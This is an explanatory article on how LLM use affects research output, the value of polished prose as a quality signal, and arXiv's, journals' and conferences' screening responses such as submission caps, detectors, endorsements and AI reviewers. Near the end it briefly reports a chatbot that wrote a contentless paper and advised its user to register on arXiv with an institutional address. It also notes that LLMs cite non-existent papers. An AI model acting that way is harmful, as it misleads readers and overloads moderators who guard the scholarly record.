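Bao and colleagues found that researchers generally used LLMs more in countries where ChatGPT was prohibited. In China, the difference appeared before legal alternatives such as Baidu's Ernie Bot were widely available, so researchers evidently found ways around the restrictions. A ban could help to separate the effect of LLMs from researchers' own choices only if it kept some of them from using the technology. Comparing output in countries with and without a ban would therefore be a poor way to measure that effect.

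Bao's team measured ChatGPT use only in abstracts, so researchers in countries with legal access may have used it more for other tasks. None of the output estimates described here relies on a ban or staggered access to an LLM. Kusumegi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gartenberg and colleagues in *Organization Science* as independent evidence, from different data and a different method, of a positive association between LLMs and output.

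### Newer models

The latest author-level estimate is 72%, for social scientists in 2025. Even that figure partly reflects older models, because journal articles often appear a year or more after they are written. It also can't show whether 2025's models increased output more than earlier ones, since the estimate could have grown just because marker words became more common.

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) uses a method that can cover the newest models without identifying who uses them. It builds a weighted average of other arXiv archives that tracks the growth of mathematics from 2018 to 2025, then compares mathematics in 2026 with the path predicted from that average. Mathematics suits this test because its growth outside Asia had changed little by 2025, and open acknowledgement of AI then rose sharply in 2026.

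The method measures only how far mathematics departs from the other archives. If AI raised output equally in all of them, the prediction would rise too, and the comparison would show no effect. The method also counts entries in arXiv's listings, where one paper can appear under several subjects, so more cross-listing could look like more output.

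## Why polished writing stopped indicating a better paper

An editor with more papers to sort has less time for each one, and the quality of the prose has long been a quick clue to which papers deserve a full reading. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that LLMs are making this clue unreliable. Their evidence for this doesn't depend on the disputed adoption dates, but it has other problems.

### Why good prose was evidence of good research

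Readers can't see how carefully a team ran its experiments or how well it understands them, so they have to infer this from visible features of the paper, called signals. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) describes two ways in which effortful behaviour such as writing can serve as a signal.

One reason polished writing used to indicate a better paper may be that authors who understand their results can explain them with less effort. The economist Michael Spence made a similar argument about degrees in 1973. Able students find a degree easier to earn, so having one is evidence of ability and can help them find work even if they never use what they studied.

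Suppose that polishing a paper takes a careful author 20 hours and a careless one 60, and that a polished paper is worth 40 hours of work to either of them. Only the careful author will polish. If an LLM cuts the time to one hour for both, both will polish, and readers can no longer use polish to tell the two authors apart. This can happen even if the LLM only halves the times, to 10 and 30 hours, because polishing is then worth the time for both authors, even though the careful one is still three times faster.

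A precise account of why an experiment needed a particular control also used to be evidence that the author understood the experiment, because few people could write one otherwise. An LLM can now write a plausible account for an author who doesn't understand it.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect this to hurt people who have no other way to establish themselves. Their example is a student in a country without a working accreditation system, whose thoughtful email might once have won a professor's attention.

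### What cheap polish does to a reader's judgement

Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should learn from a signal. In an invented example, 30% of papers are good. Before LLMs, 80% of the good papers and 30% of the weak ones are polished. The chance that a polished paper is good is then:

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.24 ÷ 0.45 = 53%

Now suppose that LLMs raise the polished share to 95% of good papers and 90% of weak ones:

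(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 ÷ 0.915 = 31%

| | Before LLMs | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any paper is good | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that a polished paper is good | 53% | 31% |
| Chance that an unpolished paper is good | 11% | 18% |
| Polished papers to read to find ten good ones | 19 | 32 |

In this example, a reader picking papers at random would have to read 33 to find ten good ones. Once authors use LLMs, reading only polished papers is hardly better. The research is as good as before, but readers have lost a way to sort it.

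Making polished writing easy to produce can make polish useless as a sign of quality, but that alone can't turn it into a sign of a worse paper. For that to happen, weak papers would have to be polished more often than good ones. The reversal in the *Science* study therefore needs a further explanation, such as heavier use of LLMs in weaker papers.

### How much prose sways expert readers

In *Writing Matters* (2023), Feld, Lines and Ross tested how much experts' opinion of a paper improves when only its prose is edited. They collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors spent about six hours on each paper, making it easier to read without changing its technical content. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones. None saw both versions of the same paper or knew about the editing.

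The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale. Their estimated chance of accepting a paper for a conference was 59% for the originals and 8.4 percentage points higher for the edited versions. They also thought the edited versions were 4.1 percentage points more likely to reach a good journal. The gains came mainly from papers that were originally badly written. For well-written papers, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

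The economists typically spent four and a half minutes on a paper. This is much less than a full peer review takes, but it is fairly close to an editor's first look or a conference committee's sorting, when a quick signal is most useful.

An earlier experiment found the opposite. In 1980, J. Scott Armstrong changed the writing in the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the clearer versions. Feld and colleagues' experiment has a stronger design because it used more papers, professional editors and judgements of whole papers. They also note that, across studies, well-written papers had more, less or about the same citation impact depending on the field and the measure. So research never established that experts reward one particular style.

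### A writing signal that collapsed

Data from the online job market Freelancer.com directly show writing failing as a signal. In April 2023, the site gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that generated a cover letter for a particular job. Employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyzed 5.8 million applications from 2023 and measured how closely each letter matched the job description.

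Before the launch, workers whose letters were closely tailored to the job were more likely to hear back from an employer. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers became negative. The tool most helped the workers who had written the least tailored letters, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on. Employers gave more weight to reputation instead. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score on the site rose by 22%.

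*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Actual hiring may not have changed that much, since Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of hiring or in completed jobs.

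Kusumegi and colleagues fear that science will shift toward judging by reputation, as employers did. If good prose no longer indicates a better paper, editors may rely on famous names and institutions, which would cancel some of the benefit LLMs bring to outsiders.

The preprint results only partly match those from Freelancer.com, where letters written without the tool also lost their value, as one would expect when readers can't tell the two kinds apart. In the *Science* study, complex prose was still associated with success in papers that showed no signs of an LLM. If reviewers had stopped trusting complex prose, they would have discounted it in those papers too. The preprint results therefore probably reflect differences between the papers more than a change in how reviewers read them.

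### Complexity is not the same as polish

Kusumegi and colleagues didn't measure polish. They measured how hard an abstract is to read, using the negative of the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula from 1948:

Writing complexity = 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) + 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words) − 206.835

An abstract that averages 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores −34. Adding five words to every sentence raises the score by 5 points. Adding 0.1 syllables per word, or 15 syllables in a 150-word abstract, raises it by 8.5. Changing one "use" to "utilize" in that abstract adds about 1.1 points.

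The formula measures only the length of sentences and words. A necessary technical term counts the same as a pretentious one, and a badly organised abstract full of long words would score as highly complex.

Other researchers interpret the same score the opposite way. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, and treated easier text as better writing. Reading Ease was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. Heavily AI-generated submissions accounted for nearly all of the decline, which the journal's editors describe as a deterioration in prose. In Feld's experiment, professional editors made papers simpler, lowering the reading level of introductions from grade 15.3 to 14.7 on a related scale.

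Text can seem more polished even when it is harder to read. Miletić and Falk found that passages improved by GPT-3.5 had longer and more complex words than the originals. They asked 20 language-technology researchers to compare 200 pairs of passages, and the researchers tended to find the LLM's versions clearer and more exciting. They only weakly preferred those versions on authenticity, and their preference on trustworthiness was not statistically significant. The five raters interviewed afterwards mostly spoke negatively about LLM writing, although the ratings overall favoured it.

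Complexity is therefore a rough measure of the kind of polish an LLM adds. It is a poor measure of good writing in general, and the study can't show that clear, well-organised prose has stopped indicating a better paper.

### The reversal

The team checked whether each preprint posted since January 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or at a conference by June 2024. The sample included about 178,000 preprints from arXiv, 59,000 from bioRxiv and 32,000 from SSRN.

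The study found that, on all three servers, LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average, both for authors with Asian names and for authors with white names. Also on all three servers, unassisted papers were more likely to reach a journal or conference if their abstracts were more complex, while assisted papers were less likely to.

The researchers had to match SSRN papers to journal articles by title, which misses papers whose titles changed. They checked 50 unmatched papers by hand and found that five had been published, three of them under slightly different titles. With a looser matching rule, they found about 5% more publications and the same pattern.

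They then repeated the test on submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that posts its reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Reviewers wrote 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions and scored each paper from 1 to 10. More complex writing was again associated with higher scores for unassisted papers and lower scores for assisted ones.

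The team also tried other features of the writing, including promotional words, such as "groundbreaking", and present participial clauses, which are built around an "-ing" verb, as in "revealing a new mechanism". LLM-assisted abstracts contain more of both.

| Share of the abstract | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participial clauses, assisted | 1.08% | 0.81% | 0.74% | 1.19% |
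| Participial clauses, unassisted | 0.48% | 0.37% | 0.25% | 0.69% |
| Promotional words, assisted | 1.64% | 1.52% | 2.05% | 2.11% |
| Promotional words, unassisted | 0.97% | 1.03% | 1.32% | 1.55% |

Both features and the number of syllables per word show the same reversal as complexity. Sentence length shows it much more weakly, so the result is mostly about vocabulary.

### How large the effects are

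The two lines in the article's graph slope in opposite directions, but the supplement's estimates show that both slopes are shallow. On arXiv, the log odds of publication rise by 0.004 for unassisted papers and fall by 0.009 for assisted ones with each additional point of complexity. When the team controlled for posting month and field, the slopes shrank to 0.002 and −0.002.

A 20-point difference in complexity is substantial, or about 35 extra syllables in a 150-word abstract. Using the slopes, the table shows what change in the odds of publication is associated with 20 more points.

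| | Unassisted papers | Assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, no controls | +8% | −16% |
| arXiv, month and field controls | +4% | −4% |
| bioRxiv, no controls | +4% | −8% |
| bioRxiv, month and field controls | +4% | −4% |
| SSRN, no controls | +17% | −10% |
| SSRN, month and field controls | +13% | −6% |

Odds are the chance of publication divided by the chance of no publication. If a paper has a 45% chance of publication, lowering its odds by 4% reduces the chance to 44%. The supplement rounds its estimates to three decimals, so the unrounded figure for assisted arXiv papers with controls could be from 2% to 6%. At ICLR, a 20-point increase in complexity is associated with a score 0.10 points higher for unassisted papers and 0.06 points lower for assisted ones, on a scale where neighbouring ratings are at least one point apart.

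On arXiv, the controls remove more than three quarters of the slope for assisted papers, so most of the raw relationship came from differences between fields and months. Fields differ in word length and in how many of their preprints reach journals, and newer preprints had less time to reach one.

It is also uncertain whether the slope for assisted preprints is negative. The slopes for assisted and unassisted preprints differ by a statistically significant amount in all seven versions of the analysis, but a reversal requires the assisted slope to be below zero. With controls, it is only −0.002 or −0.003 on the three servers, and the standard errors of the differences are 0.001 to 0.002. A slope of zero would be hard to rule out, at least on bioRxiv. There is stronger evidence that the positive relationship disappears in assisted preprints than that it turns negative.

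Complexity was a weak signal to begin with. Among unassisted arXiv papers, a 20-point increase in complexity multiplied the odds of publication by 1.04, compared with the invented example, where polish multiplied the odds that a paper was good by 2.7 before LLMs. The polish readers perceive may have been more informative than complexity, but the study didn't measure it.

For readers who can't tell which abstracts are LLM-assisted, the slope that matters is the average of the two. If 15% of abstracts are assisted, roughly the share that the detector flagged on arXiv, that average is 0.0014, which is still slightly positive. Assisted papers also have more complex prose and are published less often, which would bring the slope closer to zero. For ordinary readers in 2023 and 2024, complex prose had probably gone from a very weak sign of a better paper to almost no sign at all.

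### Other explanations for the reversal

Preprints had little time to reach a journal, from about 17 months for those posted in January 2023 to about one month for those posted in May 2024. Controlling for the month compares preprints of the same age, but it can't distinguish papers that journals rejected from papers still under review. If authors who rely on LLMs tend to post earlier drafts, their papers would take longer to come out. All of these preprints are now at least 29 months old, so checking again which ones have been published would largely settle the question. The ICLR result doesn't have this problem, because every submission in the sample received scores.

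Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. Some authors never submit their preprints to a journal, and journals differ greatly in what they accept. Feld's experiment shows that the writing changes experts' opinion of identical research, so peer review isn't an independent check on whether good writing indicates good research. Reviewers who dislike text that reads like ChatGPT could reject sound papers for that reason.

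Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but their results don't fit the idea of a disguise very well. LLM-assisted papers with complex language did slightly worse in peer review, so the reviewers seem to have noticed the weaknesses. Any deception would affect people who read only the abstract, such as an editor making a first cut or someone browsing arXiv.

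A more basic problem is that complexity may just reflect how much of an abstract the LLM wrote. The assisted group ranges from abstracts with one rewritten sentence to those that an LLM wrote entirely. LLMs make text more complex, so the most complex abstracts in this group probably contain the most LLM text. If authors who leave all the writing to an LLM also tend to do weaker research, papers with more complex abstracts would fail more often even if reviewers ignored style.

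The other writing features fit this explanation. Participial clauses and promotional words are typical of LLM text, so they would also track how much the LLM wrote. The team could test the explanation by comparing abstracts with the same alpha but different complexity, but the supplement doesn't include such a test.

### Whether LLM-assisted papers are worse

The supplement's estimates also allow a comparison of assisted and unassisted papers with equally complex abstracts. At a complexity of −25, the middle of the range the team plotted, assisted arXiv papers had about 12% lower odds of publication than unassisted ones from the same field and month. On bioRxiv and SSRN, assisted papers had 2% to 3% higher odds, which is practically no difference. At ICLR, assisted papers scored only 0.04 points lower.

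*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found a much larger gap at the same conference, using submissions from 2024 and 2025 and the same type of detector. Reviewers who showed little sign of using an LLM themselves gave LLM-assisted papers an average score of 4.15 and other papers 5.12. They also rated the assisted papers lower on soundness, contribution and presentation.

The two results differ partly because the studies classify papers differently. The *Science* study needed only an abstract to score above 0.15, while Sharma and colleagues applied that threshold to the full paper. Many authors who have an LLM tidy their abstract would pass the first test but not the second, which only 3.3% of the 2025 submissions passed. These results suggest that light use makes little difference and that heavy use goes with weaker papers. The LLM may not be the cause, because, as the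 researchers point out, less experienced authors may be more likely both to use LLMs and to submit weaker work.

The records of *Organization Science* show the same pattern. Carrigan's *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you get them published* quotes the outcomes that Gartenberg's team reported. When the detector Pangram gave an abstract an AI score above 30%, editors were nearly 30 percentage points more likely to reject the paper without sending it to reviewers. Of the papers scoring above 70%, only 3.2% were invited to revise and resubmit, less than a third of the rate for papers with little AI text. But papers scoring between 15% and 30% did slightly better than average.

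The journal's editors probably didn't recognise the text as AI-generated, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain all the rejections. Gartenberg and colleagues also found that newcomers and authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries were the most likely to write with AI, but that doing so didn't help them in review and may have hurt them. This doesn't support the hope that LLMs will remove the disadvantage of writing in a second language, at least at this journal.

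Papers written entirely by an LLM may be a different case. In *LLM-REVal (2025)*, LLM reviewers scored such papers higher than matched papers by people. The researchers then took the 15 pairs in which the LLM-written paper had the largest lead and showed them to 13 people with graduate training in computer science, without revealing who had written what. In 30 verdicts, two per pair, these judges preferred the human-written paper 17 times (57%) and the LLM-written one 10 times (33%). The sample is small, and it used the pairs on which LLM reviewers were most likely to be wrong, so it can't show how LLM-written papers compare in general. But it suggests that LLMs can still be impressed by prose that no longer impresses people.

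Other evidence suggests that assisted papers are no worse. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied 69,209 articles in health informatics. LLM-assisted articles had no consistent advantage or disadvantage in citations when compared at equal times since publication. They also appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. The team set its detector to avoid false positives, so some assisted articles probably ended up in the comparison group, which would make the groups look more alike.

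The more important limitation is that every article in the sample had already been published. If peer review rejects most of the weak LLM-assisted papers, the ones that get through should look about as good as other published papers. The same limitation applies to Filimonovic's finding that the extra articles by LLM users didn't go mainly to weak journals. These results are therefore compatible with the high rejection rates at *Organization Science*. Feng and colleagues also caution that citations and journal prestige measure recognition, not scientific quality.

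On this evidence, readers have little reason to think less of a paper because its author used an LLM to improve a few sentences. Papers with a large share of LLM text do worse in review, at least at ICLR and *Organization Science*, but no study here separates the effect of the LLM from the effect of the kind of author who relies on it so heavily.

### Reference lists as another signal

A broad and current reference list has traditionally suggested that authors know their field. LLMs might narrow such lists by steering authors to the same famous papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found no sign of this in 101.6 million citations. Compared with non-adopters, authors who adopted an LLM began to cite 11.9% more books. The works they cited were also about four and a half months newer and had 2.3% fewer citations.

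| Change after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books cited | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5% (not significant) |
| Median age of cited works | −0.44 years | −0.22 years | −0.42 years |
| Citations of cited works | −4.3% | −0.8% | −0.9% (not significant) |

These estimates use the disputed adoption dates, but the dating problem should matter less here because posting more papers doesn't by itself make an author's references newer. The last two rows are related, however, because newer works have had less time to collect citations. Authors who cite newer work will therefore usually cite less-cited work too, even if they are no more willing to look beyond the famous papers.

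The team also compared LLM-assisted and unassisted papers from 2023 and 2024 that had the same first author or the same last author, which made six comparisons per outcome across the three servers. The assisted papers cited significantly newer work in five of the six. The difference in book citations was at best marginal in one comparison and not significant in the rest. The difference in how often the cited works had themselves been cited was significant in only one. Newer references are the most reliable of the three findings. Adopters may have started citing more books in all their papers, including those without an LLM-assisted abstract, or the increase in book citations may have had another cause.

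A separate analysis uses neither the detector nor the adoption dates. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot powered by GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. arXiv's records show whether visitors arrive from Bing or Google, so the team could compare what the two groups opened before and after the launch. They used 246 million visits from the first half of 2023 and followed only people who had opened papers in both periods.

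After the launch, Bing users opened 26.3% more books than would be expected from the change among Google users. The works they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations, which matches the changes in adopters' reference lists. Many people coming from Bing still used ordinary search, which would make the chatbot's effect look smaller than it was. But the estimate would also include the effects of any other change to Bing's results around the same time. The comparison shows only which works people opened, not whether they read or cited them.

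In health informatics, Feng and colleagues found that LLM-assisted articles cited more works, from a wider range of topics, than other recent articles. They caution that some of these works may have little to do with the argument. Before LLMs, authors usually had to spend time with a neighbouring field's literature to find sources in it. An LLM can suggest sources in seconds, though sometimes they don't exist. A long and varied reference list is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the authors have read what they cite.

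## How preprint servers, journals and conferences can screen research now

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). About 300 volunteer moderators check what comes in. If they had shared October's papers equally, each would have had about 140.

Growth in arXiv submissions has also sped up. September submissions rose about 26% from 2024 to 2025, from 20,569 to about 26,000, and then about 55% to 40,363 in 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) adds that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators.

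Journals and conferences are under similar pressure. Gartenberg and colleagues reported in a 2026 editorial that submissions to *Organization Science* had risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release. Much of the increase came from manuscripts that a detector rated as heavily AI-written. Wang and colleagues cite Knight's analysis, which found that ICLR submissions grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and 59% a year afterwards. Acceptance at ICLR also became a weaker predictor of later citations, which is consistent with busier reviewers making more mistakes.

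### How much of the growth the one-third figure can explain

In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, arXiv received 17,271 submissions, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* by the science journalist Cutts (2026). Submissions had grown by about 9.5% a year since September 2016. The table extends that growth rate to September 2026 and then adds an increase in output for every author.

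| Assumption | Submissions in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Earlier growth continues | 24,500 |
| Earlier growth continues, and every author posts 10% more | 26,900 |
| Earlier growth continues, and every author posts 36.2% more | 33,300 |
| Actual figure | 40,363 |

Even if every author posted a third more papers, as the original study estimated for those who adopt language models, about 7,000 submissions a month would remain unexplained. If the increase were a tenth, which fits the later evidence better, more than 13,000 a month would remain unexplained.

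New authors probably account for part of the gap. Paul Ginsparg told Singh (2025), a researcher who studies how AI is changing scientific work, that the surge came mainly from new submitters, not arXiv's long-time contributors. The *Science* study couldn't have measured this because it left out newcomers.

Newer systems can also write whole papers. Wang and colleagues describe one that produced 166 machine-learning papers with their code and logs. The 140 that were reviewed averaged 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's, and only 11.4% of them averaged six or more. Moderators still have to look at papers like these, even when they are weak.

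Submissions have probably grown faster than posted papers. The economist who blogs as paulgp compared growth in new papers before and after 2024 and found that it sped up only modestly.

| New papers posted | Yearly growth, 2022–2024 | Yearly growth, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% |
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% |
| National Bureau of Economic Research | 5% | 9% |

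On SSRN, growth in economics and finance papers roughly doubled to 10% a year, but that estimate is based on only a few archived web pages. The machine-learning figure is surprising because submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, as 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Authors may now choose that category over machine learning, and the steepest growth may have come too late to show in a two-year average. Moderators are also rejecting a larger share of submissions than before, so some of the extra submissions never reach readers.

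### Limits on the number of submissions

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. It has also, since 2024, allowed each person no more than three submissions in progress at once. A rejected paper counts toward the monthly limit because moderators have already spent time on it. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

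arXiv's complaint is about thin papers and "salami" papers, which split one study into several. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, as Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media. Other people's work can wait days or weeks as a result.

A cap is easy to apply because nobody has to judge the papers, but for the same reason it doesn't filter out bad ones. It would also have little effect on the typical LLM user. Even with a third more papers, the average arXiv author in the *Science* study would post about three a year, while the cap allows 24.

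The cap of two papers per person per month doesn't limit the total number of submissions either. About 20,200 people submitting two papers each could have produced all of September's submissions. In October, the first month under the cap, submissions rose by another 4%. One month isn't enough to show that the policy failed, since submissions might have risen more without it. But if people who submit three or more papers a month had accounted for much of the load and had stopped at two, the total should have fallen noticeably.

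Researchers limited by arXiv's submission cap may have passed papers to their co-authors, since the cap counts only the person who submits. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting, and the biologist Avasthi (2026) notes that arXiv's guidance tells co-authors to coordinate. A paper mill, a business that sells authorship of papers, can also rotate who submits.

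Prolific authors told Times Higher Education that they had explanations for their output. Avasthi's more sympathetic examples are a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone facing a conference deadline. If a moderator mistakenly rejects one paper, the author can submit only one more that month. She also asks why the cap covers every field when the artificial intelligence category grew sixfold and the others only doubled, and why it covers everyone if a small group is to blame.

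A narrower rule would be fairer to those people, but moderators would then have to decide who is flooding the server, and the cap is meant to spare them that kind of work. arXiv could reduce the harm without adding that work by not counting a rejected paper toward the cap if the submitter has a good record.

Several journals and conferences have adopted similar limits, according to Cutts, and the Center for Open Science stopped taking submissions to its general preprint server in August 2025. Research funders have the same problem with grant applications. In *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health announced a limit of six applications a year from any principal investigator. Some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit counts everyone named as a principal investigator, so a team can't avoid it by changing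 who submits the application. arXiv could count all authors too, but people in large teams would then reach the limit through papers they barely worked on.

Fees are another way to discourage weak submissions. The *American Economic Review* raised its fee for non-members from $200 to $300 around 2019 and 2020, and in 2025 it still received fewer papers than at its 2018 peak. Paulgp suggests the higher fee may be the reason, although the pandemic began about the same time. Fees are hardest on authors without grants and would be a poor fit for a free server like arXiv.

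### Limits on kinds of paper

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped posting review, survey and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Moderators had seen many LLM-written papers of these kinds. The rule takes little work to apply, since a paper's title and abstract usually show its type.

Elazar and Antoniak used the detector Pangram to test the reasoning behind arXiv's rule on review papers. In 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3% of review papers in computer science and 23.3% of other papers, so arXiv was right that reviews are more often LLM-written. But they also estimated that computer scientists had posted 4,783 LLM-generated reviews and 26,801 other LLM-generated papers. Even if the rule stopped every LLM-generated review, about 85% of the LLM-generated papers would remain.

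These figures come from titles and abstracts. When the researchers ran Pangram on the full texts of 430 flagged papers, it classified only 58% as LLM-generated, so the true totals are probably lower. The imbalance between ordinary papers and reviews remains, because that percentage was slightly higher for ordinary papers.

The rule also affects some fields much more than others.

| arXiv computer science category | Share of papers that are reviews or position papers |
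|---|---|
| Computers and Society | 49.2% |
| Software Engineering | 23.4% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 15.8% |
| Machine Learning | 5.7% |
| Computer Vision | 2.4% |

More than half of the reviews in 2025 had no LLM flag, so the rule delays many people who wrote their own. Someone writing about AI policy may have to wait months for a journal's decision before posting, while a researcher with a weak experimental paper can post it at once. Elazar and Antoniak could examine only papers that arXiv had posted, so they may have missed many LLM-written reviews that moderators were already rejecting. If so, the rule helps moderators more than the posted papers suggest. Total submissions still kept rising quickly in the year after the rule took effect.

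### Penalties for invented references

LLMs sometimes cite papers that don't exist. An author who had checked the reference list would have noticed, so an invented reference is good evidence of carelessness, even if the writing is polished. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported that arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked LLM text, announced in May 2026, covers such references.

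Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the standard is "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a non-existent paper or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. He said an algorithm finds suspect papers and readers can report others. After the year is up, some authors must submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before arXiv treats them normally again.

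Checking whether a cited paper exists is quick, and a person can confirm the result, so wrongful bans are less likely than under a rule based on writing style. The main risk is to co-authors, because arXiv usually holds all of them responsible. It exempts people listed without their knowledge, and for collaborations with thousands of members, it leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

The rule catches only the most careless authors. Others can check that their references exist before submitting, and a real reference may have nothing to do with the claim it is cited for. As LLMs that search the literature invent fewer references, bad papers will also be less likely to contain invented ones. arXiv has not published the number of bans or any evidence that they deter people. The penalty is still worth having because honest authors need only a few minutes to check their references, but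 it can reduce the load only slightly.

### Disclosure rules

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of LLMs and said it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. A detector flagged papers for the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of submissions. The chairs could act only if they found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. ICLR also planned to penalize authors who submitted several slightly reworded versions of one paper.

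Disclosure helps readers understand how a paper came about, but it is a poor way to sort papers. Authors who had an LLM write their code are required to report it, but dishonest ones can say nothing and hope that nobody finds proof. If reviewers then mark down papers that disclose LLM use, they penalize authors for being honest. Few authors disclose LLM use, as Saad and Ting found in astronomy.

It is also unclear whether such policies change what authors do. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that AI-assisted writing grew about equally in journals with and without an AI policy, but those studies lacked data on when journals adopted their policies, so they couldn't isolate the effect. ICLR's policy is stronger than a bare request for disclosure because a chair must find something wrong with the paper itself. In practice, enforcement depends mostly on finding a false claim or invented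 reference.

### LLM detectors

Detectors estimate whether an LLM wrote a paper, but that doesn't establish whether the research is sound. They are inexpensive, but their results depend on how they are used. When the NeurIPS conference checked 969 position papers in 2026, its detector gave 28.2% of them the highest AI score. The share fell to 12.7% when the organisers applied the detector to 100-word passages. Wang and colleagues also describe a test on 50,156 peer reviews in which commercial detectors classified some human-written reviews with permitted AI polishing as entirely AI-generated.

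An editor who rejects papers because a detector flagged them will reject some authors who followed the rules. People writing in a second language are at particular risk because they have more reason to ask an LLM for help and because detectors may mistake their own writing for an LLM's.

A very high detector score can still be a reason to look more closely at a paper. At *Organization Science*, editors rejected most of the heavily AI-written manuscripts without knowing the scores, so a detector could have helped them choose which papers to examine first. Ginsparg has been building filters of this kind for arXiv, based on features such as the density of the text, the frequency of common words and a structure resembling a list of bullet points. Sigurðsson warns that such tools soon stop being useful because the models change and authors adapt. Once nearly everyone in a field uses an LLM, a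 detector that responds to light use will flag almost every paper, so it won't help anyone choose which ones to examine.

### Authors' reputations

If editors can't judge a paper by its prose, they may judge it by who wrote it. Kusumegi and colleagues fear this would hurt the outsiders whom LLMs have helped.

Reputation has always had a role at arXiv. Ginsparg described its moderation to Singh as "career review" more than peer review. A moderator who knows a field can often tell at a glance whether an author has engaged with its literature. LLMs make that harder, because each paragraph of a paper with little substance can sound reasonable, and a reader finds the gaps only by following the argument.

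Until recently, a new author could qualify to submit to arXiv with an academic email address. Ginsparg's son once asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it had written a complete paper with no real content, directed him to arXiv and advised him to register with an institutional address. Since January 2026, according to Gault, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author.

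Requiring an endorsement is fairer than relying on a famous name, because a newcomer needs to convince only one person, who spends a few minutes on it. But a student whose supervisor already posts on arXiv can get an endorsement easily, while an independent researcher may have to email strangers, who now have good reason to distrust a well-written message. The rule could also miss people determined to pad their publication lists, since friends can endorse one another. arXiv hasn't published figures on whom the rule stops. Submissions reached record levels after it took effect, so it hasn't been enough by itself.

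Conferences can limit the influence of reputation by hiding authors' names from reviewers, as many in computer science already do. This matters for AI reviewers too, since LLMs' judgments changed with an author's institution, seniority or publication history in experiments that Wang and colleagues cite.

### Trials of AI reviewers

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that journals could also use specialised AI reviewing systems to look for inconsistent methods and check claims. AI's role in review can range from giving authors private comments to recommending which papers to accept, but none of the large trials has let it make the final decision.

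Giving authors private AI feedback carries the least risk. Wang and colleagues report that, in a randomised experiment with 31,020 arXiv manuscripts, authors who received AI comments were 12.55% more likely than a control group to revise their paper within a month. The effect was larger for authors with less access to colleagues who could give feedback. This is one of the few interventions that seem to help such authors more than better-connected ones, although a revision isn't necessarily an improvement.

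In 2025, ICLR used an AI system that suggested improvements to reviews but didn't write them or set scores. It made suggestions on 18,946 reviews, chosen at random from 44,831, and the reviewers changed 5,031 of them. Judges considered the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to handle them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how all 22,977 papers that went to full review received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

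The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then wrote a review, criticised it and revised it. Biswas and colleagues used this design because simply asking an LLM for a review gives poor results. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

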